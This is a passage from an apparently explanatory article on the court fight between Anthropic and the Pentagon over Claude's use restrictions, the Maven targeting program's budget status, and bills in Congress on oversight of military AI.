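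The courts agree on more of the facts than their results suggest. The district court found that Anthropic cannot change or switch off a deployed model. The appeals court answered that Anthropic shapes each new version in training, and that the department cannot keep using old versions indefinitely. The natural remedy is to test each new version before using it, which the department and its cloud providers already do. The district court saw nothing in the record to explain why that would not be enough, though the department's own 30-day target makes such testing harder.

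Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, would have limited the 2018 law to deliberate and deceptive subversion. She warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label, Bot Mutiny reports. Anthropic made a similar argument when it asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in late November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the panel's ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems.

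Other developers have been more accommodating, at least in public. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the department "safety theater". Amodei was describing a rival's deal, and an outsider would need to see the contract to judge whether he was right.

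A limit that only one supplier insists on mostly changes which supplier the military uses. If four companies offer equally good models and only one forbids autonomous weapons, the military loses nothing by buying from the other three, and the ban protects nobody. The ban would matter if that company's model were much better than the rest, or if all four companies imposed it. But the department's case for "any lawful use" has merit on the question of who should decide, because elected governments, unlike companies, answer to voters for how they fight. Anyone who accepts that argument has to rely on the law for protection, and there is little law on military AI.

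### Maven's budget and the bills in Congress

In March 2026, while the military was still investigating the strike on the school in Minab, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives it its own place in the long-term budget. According to Foreign Policy In Focus, the aim is to secure Maven's funding and spread the system across the armed forces. A permanent programme is harder to cancel than an experiment, and it also gives Congress a budget item to attach conditions to.

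Congress has so far asked mainly for information. The Congressional Research Service notes that the defence secretary must tell the defence committees within 30 days of changing directive 3000.09, and must report every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons the United States approves and deploys. The secretary can therefore loosen the directive before telling Congress. As of April 2026, Congress had passed no law on the defence department's use of AI models or on how reliable they must be. It could write the directive into law or withhold money from particular uses. Members had introduced bills, including S. 4113 in the current Senate.

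The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year addresses a gap left by both Directive 3000.09 and Anthropic's terms. The directive governs weapons, but Maven recommends targets to people. The bill would require the Pentagon to extend its AI policy to systems that materially influence planning, target development, weapon selection or recommendations to attack. It would not automatically suspend a system after a disaster. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) saw important gaps in how the measures senators were considering in July would protect civilians. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, were still proposing questions for members to ask the department about AI targeting and its safeguards against civilian harm.

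How much extending a policy to Maven helps civilians depends on what the policy requires. If the requirement is appropriate human judgement, an officer with 20 seconds per target may satisfy it. The 2004 law on force protection is a possible model for firmer requirements. Congress could require the Pentagon to set a maximum false-alarm rate for each targeting program, test every new version against that limit on cases that include schools, clinics and homes, and report the result before spending the next year's money. If the Pentagon objected that publishing the rates would show an enemy how to fool the software, it could give them to the defence committees in secret, as it does with much other information.
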